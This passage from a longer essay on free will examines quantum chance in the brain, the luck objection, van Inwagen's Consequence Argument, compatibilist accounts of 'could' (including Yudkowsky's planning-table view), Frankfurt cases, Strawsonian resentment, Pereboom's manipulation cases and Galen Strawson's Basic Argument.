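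Even if quantum events are undetermined, they may be too small or too brief to matter in a brain. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition, a quantum state that combines several possibilities, would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds there, whereas the known processes of neurons take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. The 10⁻¹³-second estimate was for microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition in microtubules. He had considered a disturbance travelling along the tube, whereas their theory is about proteins in the tube that are in two shapes at once. They estimated that this kind would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, and argued that conditions inside the cell might lengthen this to as much as a tenth of a second.

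This dispute matters to anyone who thinks the brain uses superpositions to think, but Kane and Balaguer need much less. When a superposition breaks down, however quickly, one result occurs rather than another, and in textbook quantum mechanics nothing determines which. Kane quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who sees no evidence that the nervous system displays quantum entanglement but thinks we can't rule out that chaos in the brain amplifies tiny quantum fluctuations. In a chaotic system, very small differences grow into large ones.

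Neurons are noisy. When an electrical impulse reaches the end of a neuron, it does not always make the neuron release the chemical that carries the signal onwards, and neurons sometimes release the chemical without any impulse. Moore reports that neuroscientists describe this in terms of probabilities. But people also describe coin tosses that way, and a tossed coin may follow deterministic laws that we lack the information to apply. We would expect unpredictable release whether or not the brain contains real chance. Neuroscientists have also found the same noise in squid and in neurons in a dish, so noise alone is not enough for free will.

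### Where control comes from

Potter and colleagues think that most philosophers, including libertarians, have misunderstood what chance in the brain would be like. They reject a view they call "determinism-plus-randomness", in which the brain is deterministic except when a random quantum event is amplified until it changes a decision. There is little evidence that single quantum events generally affect whether a neuron fires, or that mammals' decisions generally depend on single firings. Brains tend to be built so that such details make no difference.

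In their alternative, pervasive indefiniteness, nothing physical is ever in a perfectly exact state. An exact position would be a number with endless decimal places, and they argue that a finite region of space can't hold that much information. So after a certain number of decimal places, there is no fact about where an object is.

In a chaotic system, the missing decimals matter. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation with slightly rounded numbers, and the result eventually looked nothing like the original run. Simulations of three black holes orbiting one another depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, which Potter and colleagues take to be the smallest possible division of space. They think brains are chaotic too, and large molecules in a cell undergo about 10¹⁴ collisions every second. If they are right, the present state of Ted's brain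 would always leave many futures open, and the range would widen the further ahead one looked.

A determinist can reject the step about information, because a stone might have an exact position without anything storing the digits, as particles do in de Broglie and Bohm's theory. Chaos supports the argument only if that step is sound, since a chaotic system can be fully deterministic but impossible to predict, as Allori and Bricmont emphasise. The argument is therefore a reason to take indeterminism seriously, but not proof of it.

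Potter and colleagues' argument for pervasive indefiniteness is less useful to libertarians than what they infer from it. If the future is always open, nobody needs to find the place where freedom enters Ted's brain. The hard question is "where does the control come from?" Ted's body could have done countless things, and somehow he got it to the fridge. Their answer is that the low-level laws don't fully determine what happens, and the way an organism is organized settles some of what they leave open by constraining what its parts do. Ted can steer himself this way without controlling each molecule.

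Pervasive indefiniteness would be a problem for Kane's distinction between undetermined choices that form a character and determined actions that flow from it. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* makes a similar objection, arguing that Kane's own naturalistic assumptions make every choice undetermined. The objection does limited damage to Kane's theory, because he says only that actions flowing from a settled character may be determined, and they would still be free if they were undetermined.

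Ted's organisation may rule out nearly everything his body might have done and still leave two sensible options, getting up and staying put. The harder problem is explaining how it is up to him which one he takes.

### The luck objection

Suppose John steals the money from the poor box, and that nothing settled this beforehand. We can then imagine a second world, exactly like the first up to the moment of choice, in which he doesn't steal it. The two Johns had the same character, the same reasons and the same thoughts, so nothing about John explains why he stole in one world and not in the other. According to the luck objection, the difference is just luck, and John isn't responsible for it.

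Peter van Inwagen makes a similar point by imagining that God rewinds the universe. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and her choice is undetermined. She lies. God then returns the universe to the moment before her choice a thousand times, letting events run again each time. In van Inwagen's figures, which *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, Alice tells the truth in 493 of the 1,001 runs and lies in 508. Lara Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* uses an example in which the two outcomes are not equally likely. Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000, so the proportion seems to be settling at 30 per cent.

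These are the numbers we would expect from a coin weighted to land heads 30 per cent of the time. In about 95 of every hundred sets of a thousand tosses, such a coin would land heads between 272 and 328 times. In a version of the argument from the University of Notre Dame, we are about to watch the 5,087th replay of Alice's choice. It seems random whether she will lie this time. But nothing distinguishes this replay from the original occasion, so it was random then too, and a random outcome isn't up to her.

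Buchak denies that we have any reason to expect the proportion to settle down. We expect it to because of the law of large numbers, but that law applies only if Alice has a fixed chance of lying each time, which is what van Inwagen set out to show. Without a fixed chance, she might lie once, then tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about a tenth and nine tenths forever.

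| Replays so far | Lies if the chance is about 30 per cent | Lies in Buchak's alternating series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 35 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 326 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 3,076 | 9,091 |

Buchak is right that van Inwagen assumes a fixed chance, but few libertarians can use her reply. If Alice's decision consists of quantum events, physics seems to give it a chance of happening, at least once we specify the physical circumstances. Buchak concedes that a theorist who describes decisions this way may find it hard to deny that decisions have such chances. And John's case involves no probabilities. The two Johns act differently, and nothing beforehand explains the difference, whether or not John had a definite chance of stealing.

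Many libertarians instead accept that a free act has a definite chance of happening and deny that this makes it unfree. Someone might be 99 per cent likely to keep a promise, and we don't think he keeps it less freely because of that. This seems right when the chance reflects what he cares about. It is less convincing for Alice if her concerns don't settle her choice and something random has to.

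### Replies to the luck objection

Kane imagines three assassins who each try to shoot a prime minister and succeed. Because of undetermined events in their arms, one had a 50 per cent chance of hitting the target and another 80 per cent, while the third was certain to hit it. They are equally guilty, so having less control over whether an attempt succeeds does not make someone less responsible when it does. This is a good reply to the claim that chance always reduces responsibility. But chance affected only whether each assassin hit the target after he had decided to kill, whereas in John's case it affects the decision itself.

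Kane has a further reply in his 2021 version. The objection assumes that John might have chosen honesty after the same deliberation that led him to steal. Kane now holds that John could only have failed to choose at that moment, and would have needed further thought before choosing honesty. But the objection applies equally to the difference between a John who steals at three o'clock and one who goes on thinking and may never steal. Kane accepts that some arbitrariness remains. He says that what came before such a choice cannot completely explain it, because the person is trying out a way of living that only the future can justify. A critic may reply that this describes what John is doing without showing that it was up to him.

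Mele has pressed the luck objection hard, but he rejects its conclusion. A person's past choices affect which options he later faces and how likely he is to take each, so he may be partly responsible for the odds. If John was dishonest in small ways for years, he is partly responsible for having had a high chance of stealing. A person's earliest choices can't depend on previous ones, but Mele points out that a small child has only a little responsibility anyway. Suppose a boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, although there was some chance that he would. It seems wrong to say he deserves no credit. This makes the objection less troubling, but anyone who thinks luck removes all responsibility will say that the boy has none, and so his early choices can't make him responsible for the odds of his later ones.

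Christopher Franklin replies that the agent's reasons do explain why he does one thing and not the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, John's need for money made stealing more likely and caused him to steal. If he had walked away, his wish to act rightly would have caused that. This shows that the choice wasn't a random twitch, but it doesn't explain why he acted on his need for money, since each reason was equally strong in both worlds.

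Seth Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians can't plausibly tell undetermined choices from outcomes that someone has openly randomised. In his cases, as Moore recounts them, a particle in remote space swerves or doesn't, a receiver in Alice's brain picks up the result, and she lies or tells the truth accordingly. Further cases move the random process into her head, until the only difference from ordinary Alice is that a device, rather than her own neurons, passes on the result. Franklin thinks this difference is crucial because the device produces the "choice" in place of Alice's reasons, whereas in ordinary Alice her reasons cause it.

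Moore answers by moving the device to an earlier stage. In his version, it makes the reasons for lying suddenly seem attractive to Alice, and those reasons cause her to lie. A random device has still settled what she would do. Franklin could reply that the device tampers with her reasons and ordinary neurons don't. But then it matters where the reasons came from, and it is no longer enough that they caused the choice.

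Agent causalists reply that if Leo himself causes his decision to tell the truth, the difference between telling the truth and lying comes from how he uses his free will, not from luck. Van Inwagen doesn't accept this, because Leo would also cause different decisions in different replays. The reply works only if causing a decision is a way of controlling it even when nothing else settles which decision is made. Agent causalists do at least identify something that settles it, Leo himself, while event-causal theories don't unless they can find it in the person's reasons or efforts.

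### Whether chance adds control

Even if the luck objection fails and chance takes no control away, it may still add none. Imagine two Teds with the same thirst and reasoning, who both decide to fetch the beer. Earlier events made the decision inevitable for the first Ted but left the second a 30 per cent chance of staying on the sofa. The simplest event-causal theory agrees with compatibilists about every other requirement for free will, so on that theory only the 30 per cent chance could give the second Ted more control.

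Allori and Bricmont think chance in the brain would not give a person free choice. In their example, a writer has a 40 per cent chance of typing one sentence and a 60 per cent chance of typing another. The future is open, but physical laws govern which sentence appears, and the writer has no more control over random laws than over deterministic ones.

Franklin and Ekstrom answer that the second Ted had the opportunity to do otherwise, and that having this opportunity is itself more control. Libertarians needn't think of chance as something an agent uses. Unlocking a cell door doesn't make a prisoner any better at walking, but he can't leave while it's locked. The comparison is imperfect, because the prisoner can use the open door by deciding to go through it. For Ted, the decision itself is open, and he has no further decision with which to use that opportunity.

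Moore raises a similar objection against Balaguer, Franklin and Kane. A leaf on a river causes a splash when it hits a rock, but it doesn't steer. Moore thinks that if Pablo's decision is just a set of quantum events he can't direct, he controls it no more than the leaf controls the splash. Moore sees more hope in a theory in which a person's effort is distinct from the brain processes underlying it and has effects of its own, although that theory would have to be made consistent with causal closure.

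Kane does have an account of steering, which he illustrates with Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to let his companion fall in order to save himself. The thought unnerves the climber so much that he loses his grip on the rope. His desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Kane says this is because the climber, as a whole system, wasn't guiding the process by correcting errors and keeping it aimed at a goal, which Pablo can do but a leaf can't.

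But Kane acknowledges that this kind of guidance could also exist in a deterministic world. Chance adds only that the past did not settle what the person would choose. That matters only if the Consequence Argument is sound. If it is not, Pablo could have all the control he needs without any chance in his brain.

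## Free will as ordinary decision-making

Compatibilists think that a free choice needs no mechanism beyond those people ordinarily use to deliberate and act. They have to explain why the Consequence Argument doesn't refute them, and how Ted differs from a man who fetches a beer under hypnosis, since in a deterministic world both men's actions result from causes beyond their control.

### Doing otherwise if one had chosen to

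Hume defined liberty in 1748 as the power to act or not to act, as one's will determines. We can stay still if we choose to and move if we choose to, so everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has liberty. Hume thought that motives cause actions as regularly as other causes in nature produce their effects, and that responsibility depends on this. He argued that we blame people for acts that came from something lasting in their character, and that an act without such a cause would give us no reason to think worse of them.

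G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer later defended the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise". On this reading, "Ted could have stayed on the sofa" means that he would have stayed if he had chosen to. Determinism implies that Ted was not going to choose to stay, but it doesn't imply that he would have gone to the fridge even if he had.

A person who would act if she chose to may still be unable to choose. Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, considers someone whom a hypnotist has manipulated into not wanting to go for a walk. She would go if she wanted to, but she is not free to go, because she is not free to want it. Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, makes a logical point adapted from Keith Lehrer. If a man doesn't try to speak in public, and can't do it unless he tries, it follows that he can't speak in public,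 but not that he would fail if he tried. So "he can" and "he would if he tried" don't mean the same thing.

Some recent compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin, say instead that abilities are dispositions, which a person keeps while not using them. Someone who speaks English and French keeps her ability to speak French while she is speaking English. List answers with the example of a pianist who can generally play a Beethoven sonata perfectly but freezes at an audition. She still has her general ability, but she can do little at that moment to play better. When we blame people, we care about what they could do at the time.

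The conditional reading still has defenders. Andrew Latham argues in a book that our ordinary concept of free will is conditional, as Bauer (2026) reports in *Hot Off The Press*.

### A chooser with three options

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, tried to explain where the idea of "could" comes from. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), he argues that philosophers try to answer whether people have free will when they should first ask how human minds come to produce the question. Even a proof that nobody has free will would not explain what happens in the head of someone who thinks she has it. He also rejects explanations based only on the belief's benefits, such as a cheerful outlook that helped people's ancestors, because they don't explain how the feeling of having free will arises.

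Yudkowsky's own explanation, in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), starts from simple planning programs. Such a program takes the present state and labels as "reachable" every state that some series of actions would lead to. A person who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can label Berkeley reachable without setting off. The program has to begin by labeling its own basic actions reachable, or it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky thinks people instinctively follow a similar procedure, and that the feeling of "I could" is what the label feels like from the inside.

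Suppose Ted is completely deterministic. To decide among three actions, he imagines doing each in turn, works out what would follow, and scores the results by how much he cares about them. Then he does whichever scored highest.

| If Ted were to | Thirst and pleasure | Missing some of the game | Flatmate's annoyance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| take the beer | +8 | −1 | −2 | 5 |
| drink tap water | +5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
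| stay on the sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ted takes the beer, and he would take it every time in exactly these circumstances. Anyone who had the table could have predicted it. But Ted still had to compare all three rows to find out which one he would act on, even though he was never going to act on the other two.

Under determinism, "Ted could have drunk water" can mean that water was one of the options he compared and that he would have got it if he had picked it. The sentence would have been false if the water had been cut off, even though he would still have taken the beer. His choice also depended on the scores. If he had known that his flatmate was saving the beer for a guest, the annoyance might have counted for −4, the beer would have totalled 3, and Ted would have drunk water.

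Yudkowsky accepts the odd-sounding consequence that "I could jump off that cliff" and "it is physically impossible that I will jump off that cliff" can both be true. Jumping is an option the speaker can reach, but their decision procedure will never select it. He thinks people wrongly infer from determinism's single future that every option but one is impossible in the way that drinking from a dry tap is impossible. He thinks they also confuse two uses of "could". "I could have a heart attack at any time" is about chance, while "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" would be about control.

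He finds a related mistake in the worry that physics leaves nothing for people to do. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008) he suggests that we imagine "me" and "physics" as separate causes competing to settle the future, so that if physics settles all of it, I settle nothing. Nobody asks whether your hand picked up the cup or whether your fingers, thumb and palm did, because we can see how those parts make up a hand. We can't see how atoms make up a person. On this view, Ted's comparison of his options is itself one of the physical processes that got him to the fridge, and without it he would have stayed where he was. Whether a person's reasons can be causes alongside the neurons depends on what causal closure rules out.

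Yudkowsky goes further and says that control requires determinism, at least in the parts of the world that someone controls. This is too strong. Control needs a reliable connection between what Ted decides and what he does, but a law that made the connection 99 per cent reliable would give him nearly as much control as one that made it certain.

Yudkowsky's account is a plausible explanation of why several futures feel open to us, although he offers no experiments to support it. It is weaker as a defence of free will. "I could, if I wanted to" is the conditional reading again, and the hypnotised woman's table would also have a row for the walk. An incompatibilist can accept everything he says about tables and still hold that, given the past and the laws of nature, only one row could have been chosen.

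### Van Inwagen's argument, premise by premise

Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, set out van Inwagen's most widely discussed version of the Consequence Argument. It uses the phrase "no choice about" in a special sense. Nobody has a choice about something if it is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. Two rules govern the phrase:

- **Rule Alpha:** if something is true as a matter of logic, nobody has a choice about it.
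- **Rule Beta:** if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether p leads to q, then nobody has a choice about q.

Let P describe the whole state of the world at some time before there were people, and let L state all the laws of nature. Then, if determinism is true:

1. As a matter of logic, if P and L are both true, Ted takes the beer. This follows from the definition of determinism.
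2. So, as a matter of logic, if P is true, then if L is true Ted takes the beer. This only rearranges step 1.
3. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about what step 2 states.
4. Nobody has a choice about P. This is the premise that the past is fixed.
5. By Beta, from 3 and 4, nobody has a choice about whether Ted takes the beer if L is true.
6. Nobody has a choice about L. This is the premise that the laws are fixed.
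7. By Beta, from 5 and 6, nobody has a choice about whether Ted takes the beer.

The same argument applies to any other action, so compatibilists who think people can do otherwise must reject one of its two premises or one of its two rules.

David Lewis rejected the premise about laws in 1981. He agreed that nobody can do anything that would itself break a law, such as throwing a stone faster than light. But he thought that Ted could have stayed on the sofa, and that if he had, one of the actual laws would not have held. A tiny event contrary to that law, perhaps a few neurons firing differently, would have happened just before his choice. Ted would not have caused that event, so his staying would not itself have broken a law. Cyr and Gilley note that Lewis's reply also gives up the claim that the past is fixed, since the event would have come before Ted's choice.

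Other compatibilists hold the laws fixed and say that if Ted had stayed, the past would have been different all the way back, though they don't mean that he could have changed it. Cyr and Gilley think both replies have a drawback, because we normally take what is open to us at a given moment to depend on what has already happened and on the actual laws. This seems right about everyday thinking. Someone with a broken leg can't run today, even if she could have run had she not fallen yesterday. But in everyday thinking we hold large, relevant facts fixed, such as the broken leg, and it isn't obvious that we also hold fixed the position of every particle before there were people.

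Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a separate problem with rule Beta. In their example, Ted has a coin that he could toss but doesn't. Nobody has a choice about the coin not landing heads, since nobody can make a tossed coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. But Ted does have a choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails, because if he tossed it, it would land one way or the other. Alpha and Beta together imply that he has no such choice, so at least one of them is false.

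Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed his definition. He now said that nobody has a choice about something if it is true and nobody could have done anything that might have made it false. Ted could have tossed the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so he had a choice about whether it landed heads and the counterexample fails. The new definition makes Beta hard to deny. It also moves the dispute to the premises, because step 6 now states that nobody could have done anything such that a law might have been false, which Lewis denied.

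McKenna (2023), in *A timid response to the consequence argument*, contends that defenders of Beta have no good examples that don't already assume what they want to prove. Suppose the sun is going to explode and nobody can prevent it. Then nobody has a choice about the end of life on Earth. Beta works here, but nothing people decide makes any difference in this example. By contrast, the past leads to Ted's having the beer only through his decision to have it, so a compatibilist can say that the example doesn't show whether Beta holds in cases like his.

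Vallicella's *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism* describes a different reply, from Daniel Dennett. One might argue that there are no mammals, because every mammal needs a mammal for a mother and mammals have not existed forever. The argument fails because mammals evolved gradually from reptiles. Dennett thinks that events that are up to people similarly developed from events that were not. Vallicella finds this creative but asks which step of the Consequence Argument it refutes. It doesn't seem to refute any, but it is a better answer to Kane's demand for ultimate responsibility.

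### Which facts to hold fixed

Christian List agrees with incompatibilists that free will requires a real possibility of doing otherwise, and that the conditional reading is too weak. But he thinks people can have this possibility even if physics is deterministic.

He distinguishes the physical state of the world, which specifies every particle, from what he calls an agential state, the state of a person and their surroundings as psychology would describe it. Very many arrangements of particles would make an agential description such as "Ted is thirsty, likes beer and is watching football" true. If physics is deterministic, each arrangement leads to only one future, but one might lead to Ted getting up and another to him staying put. The psychological description doesn't determine which will happen, so both are possible for Ted.

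List proves that determinism at the physical level is consistent with indeterminism at the agential level. In his model, a history assigns a state to every moment, and determinism holds if any two physical histories that are the same up to some moment are the same forever after. He then translates each physical state into the corresponding agential state. Because many physical states translate into the same agential state, two histories can have the same agential states up to some moment and different ones afterward.

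List thinks questions about what people can do should be answered by describing them as agents, because the best scientific theories of behaviour describe them that way. Economists explain a choice by listing a person's options, and adding an option can change what they predict even if the person wouldn't choose it. List argues that if we believe in magnetic fields because physicists need them, we should believe in options because behavioural scientists need them. Ordinary speech fits this too. "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" means that he could have done so given his capacities as an agent, not given the entire history of every particle.

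Cyr and Gilley reply that the agential facts depend on the physical ones. If we hold fixed the laws and all the physical facts about the past, Ted has only one possible future. He gets a second only if we leave out some of those facts. Leaving them out amounts to denying that the past or the laws are fixed, as other compatibilists do, without a new reason. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, List calls it a category mistake to mix the two levels of description. But Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, derives a link between them from assumptions List is committed to. In Gebharter's model, determinism in physics makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise.

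Knowles accepts List's general strategy but thinks List holds the wrong facts fixed. Small-scale facts sometimes matter. For example, whether a thief can bend a piece of shiny metal with his teeth depends on whether its atoms are gold. List also holds too much fixed when he includes a person's preferences. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy, we first list the flavours on the van and then consider his tastes. In the same way, the tap and the fridge determine which rows belong in Ted's table, and what he cares about determines the scores.

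Knowles therefore holds fixed everything except the person's will (their character, values, desires and intentions). Ted could have stayed on the sofa if nothing outside his will ruled it out. Knowles leaves the will out because doing so makes sense of excuses. If a bank clerk hands over money at gunpoint, she can say that anyone would have done the same in her situation, so her act doesn't reflect badly on her. If the situation includes her own desires, the excuse becomes "anyone exactly like me would have done the same", which Knowles says reads more like an admission of guilt.

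This is the best of the compatibilist accounts of "could", because it explains why anyone should care about the possibilities it describes. It also handles the case of the hypnotised woman, since what stops her from walking is outside her will. But it depends on distinguishing what belongs to a person's will from what merely got into it, which is difficult because parents put desires into people as hypnotists do.

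### Responsibility without alternatives

Harry Frankfurt thought compatibilists needn't explain how people could do otherwise. When we say "I had no choice" to avoid blame, we seem to assume that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt 1969) argues that this is false.

In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will intervene only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against it. He would then make Jones decide the other way, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had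 not been there. Frankfurt concludes that the lack of an alternative excuses people only when it is why they acted as they did.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains a common reply, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs a sign to go by, such as a twitch that Jones's face always makes when he is about to decide the other way. Jones could have twitched, so he had an alternative. But an involuntary twitch seems too slight to make the difference between guilt and innocence. Incompatibilists also object that the sign can't be a sure guide unless it fixes the decision, which no libertarian would accept for a free choice. Frankfurt anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that any decision has causally connected earlier and later phases, and that nothing in his example requires still earlier events to fix the first phase. A libertarian who thinks the final moment of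 decision must be open will not accept this answer.

If Frankfurt is right, compatibilists can concede the Consequence Argument. Cyr's *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?* defines semicompatibilism as the view that the freedom required for responsibility is compatible with determinism, even if the freedom to do otherwise is not. Semicompatibilists still need to say what freedom responsibility requires.

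In 1971, Frankfurt proposed an answer based on people's desires about their own desires. One addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him, and he takes the drug against his own will. Another, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. According to Pomona College's notes on the essay, neither has free will, because the unwilling addict doesn't have the will he wants and the wanton has no view about which will to have. A person exercises free will when she brings her will into line with the one she wants.

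This explains why hypnosis usually takes away freedom, but not always. Lecture notes from MIT give the case of someone who pays a hypnotist to remove his desire for cigarettes. He acts freely afterwards, because he has the desires he wanted to have. But if a hypnotist implants both a desire and the desire to have it, the two match, and Frankfurt's theory seems to imply that the victim is free.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a different account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They keep fixed the kind of process that actually led to the act and ask what it would have produced given other reasons. Ted's deliberation passes this test, since he would have drunk water if the beer had been for a guest. Jones's deliberation also passes, because Black took no part in it. Through the process, the person must be able to recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons, including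 moral ones, and in at least one possible situation the process must lead him to act on a good reason to do otherwise. The process must also be his own, which requires that he came to see himself as a fair target of other people's praise and blame.

Requiring a person to respond to only one reason seems too lenient. In Alfred Mele's example, a man with a terror of open spaces would leave his house if it were on fire but not for his daughter's wedding. He responds to one strong reason, but we would hardly blame him for missing the wedding. Compatibilists can require more responsiveness, but then they have to say how much. McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists face a luck problem too, and that responsiveness to reasons isn't enough to solve it.

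### Resentment and its excuses

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from how we treat one another. Strawson describes an "optimist", who thinks determinism is harmless because blame and punishment would still help regulate behaviour, and a "pessimist", who thinks this leaves out whether anyone deserves them. He thought the pessimist was right that something was missing, but wrong to demand that determinism be false in order to supply it. According to The Open University, Strawson was not sure he knew what determinism was.

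Strawson began with gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, love and hurt feelings, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show us. We drop our resentment when an act showed no ill will, as when someone treads on our hand by accident, or when the person is a small child or severely disturbed, so that we can't treat him as we treat most adults. Determinism doesn't imply that every act is an accident, or that every adult is a child or disturbed, so it gives us no reason to stop resenting people.

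Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, observes that readers usually take Strawson to mean either that we are psychologically unable to give up attitudes such as resentment, or that nobody can question a whole practice using ideas that belong to it. Neither reading explains why he twice accuses his opponent of a contradiction. Strawson thought no consistent theory could imply that abnormality is everyone's normal condition. This argument works only if "abnormal" means unusual, because if we excuse disturbed people for lacking some capacity, determinism might show that everyone lacks it.

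### Manipulated choosers

Derk Pereboom argues that determinism does resemble an excuse we already accept, manipulation. In four cases, first published in full in *Living without Free Will* (2001), Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. Each time, Plum meets the compatibilists' conditions. He endorses the desire he acts on, nobody is threatening him, and he would have refrained if the reasons had been different enough.

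1. Neuroscientists who can control Plum's brain by radio make him reason selfishly just before he decides.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him so thoroughly as a child that he often reasons selfishly.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and he often reasons selfishly.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in case 1. He finds no difference between each case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control produced his decision in all four cases.

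Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the cases. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, holds that people under direct manipulation don't even act intentionally. If so, Plum escapes blame in case 1 for a reason that doesn't apply in case 4. This doesn't address case 2, where nobody interferes with Plum as an adult. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the programmed Plum's way of reasoning isn't his own, but the neuroscientists might have programmed him to regard it as his own. Others say it matters that someone else is using Plum. Pereboom answers that we would judge Plum the same way if a machine that nobody had designed did the programming.

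McKenna prefers to start with case 4, where a compatibilist sees no reason to excuse the ordinary Plum. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, Plum is also responsible in case 1, and so are the neuroscientists. That is hard to believe, but as Pereboom describes the case, Plum's own character and judgement are fully at work while others control his brain, and it is easy to imagine a puppet instead.

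The cases seem to me a serious problem for compatibilists, who must either blame some victims of manipulation or explain why a history of manipulation excuses a person when an ordinary deterministic history does not. They don't help libertarians much either, because Plum would hardly seem more to blame if the neuroscientists' signal gave him only an 80 per cent chance of deciding to kill.

### The charge of changing the subject

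Many critics think that compatibilists defend something real but wrongly call it free will. Immanuel Kant called their view a "wretched subterfuge" and compared the freedom it offers to that of a turnspit, which also moves by itself once wound up. William James complained in 1884 of a "quagmire of evasion". The psychologist Joachim Krueger (2026) makes the same charge in *Free Will: Reality and Perception*. He says compatibilists show that people form intentions and act on them, which nobody disputes, and then present this as proof of free will. He thinks only the libertarian claim is worth debating. He adds that under determinism there is no distinction between causes inside a person and causes outside.

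In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett replied by asking what we want when we want free will. He thought we want to decide what to do wisely, in the light of what we expect and care about, without being under anyone else's control. Determinism threatens none of this. If someone insists that we also need to be able to act differently given exactly the same past, Dennett asks what good that would do us.

Whether defining free will as ordinary decision-making changes the subject depends on which part of the old idea was essential. When physicists split the atom, they concluded that atoms are divisible, although the word had meant "indivisible". But when people stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there were no witches, rather than keeping the word for women who know about herbs. Philosophers can't settle which case free will resembles just by looking at how people use the term. Philosophy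 Break's *Compatibilism* cites Fischer's complaint that popular writers often argue about free will without defining it. People without philosophical training also give answers that may shift with their wish to blame someone.

Krueger is right that determinism makes no distinction between inner and outer causes. But people do distinguish them when deciding whether to blame someone, and the bank clerk's excuse shows that they have reasons to. Krueger ends by accepting that we can own our decisions and the moral emotions that go with them. That is much of what compatibilists wanted to defend, so his disagreement with them is largely about terminology.

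Pereboom, by contrast, could let compatibilists keep the word "free" and still deny that Ted deserves blame for taking the beer.

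## The case that no one has free will

Free will sceptics agree that people deliberate, choose and act on their choices. They deny that this gives anyone the control that would make them deserve blame or praise just for what they did. Some sceptics argue only from what responsibility requires, so their argument would apply however the world works. Others rely on what scientists have found about behaviour and the brain. A flaw in one argument would not affect the other.

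### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, thinks that "true" moral responsibility is impossible. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, explains the idea by the story of heaven and hell. If people were truly responsible, it would at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of them. Nobody has to believe in hell to understand this, and Strawson thinks many atheists have believed that they are responsible in this way. His case against it, which he calls the Basic Argument, goes like this when applied to Ted:

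1. Ted took the beer for a reason, so what he did depended on what he was like mentally, for example on how much he cared about beer and about his flatmate.
2. To be truly responsible for taking it, he must be truly responsible for being like that, at least in the respects that mattered.
3. For this, he must have consciously chosen to be like that, and succeeded.
4. He could make such a choice only if he already had some preferences or values to choose by.
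5. To be truly responsible for that choice, he must be truly responsible for those earlier preferences, so he must have chosen them too, by the light of still earlier ones.
6. This never comes to an end. Ted can't have completed an infinite series of choices, so he is not truly responsible for taking the beer.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. Suppose Ted decides to become more considerate and starts writing his flatmate's name on the food he mustn't eat. He tries this because he already minds being selfish, and he keeps it up as long as his existing self-discipline lasts. His concern and his self-discipline eventually trace back to his genes and early childhood, which he didn't choose. Some of the influences on him may have been random, but he didn't choose those either.

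Strawson's argument does not depend on whether determinism is true, as he says in *The Bounds of Freedom*. The Consequence Argument, by contrast, does not apply if the past leaves the future open. Strawson adds that there are powerful scientific reasons for denying ultimate responsibility, including one from Einstein's theory of special relativity, but he sets them aside.

### Whether responsibility requires making oneself

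Almost all of Strawson's students found the argument convincing, and only two rejected it in fifteen years. Most philosophers who reject it deny step 2, for several reasons.

Compatibilists say that Ted is responsible if he is a normal adult acting without compulsion, whatever made him the way he is. Strawson agrees that this is true in one sense of "responsible". But he thinks that most people have a stronger kind of responsibility in mind when they ask whether someone deserves to suffer for what he did, and that they believe they have it themselves.

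Others say that the self stands apart from its own character. On this view, Ted's desires give him reasons to take the beer, his conscience gives him reasons not to, and Ted himself decides between them. Strawson replies that this self must decide as it does either because of what it is like or partly at random. If what it is like explains the decision, we can ask whether it made itself that way, and the regress starts again. An agent causalist will deny that these are the only two options, because she thinks Leo can settle a question without anything about him having settled it beforehand. Strawson's argument therefore gives her no new reason to change her mind.

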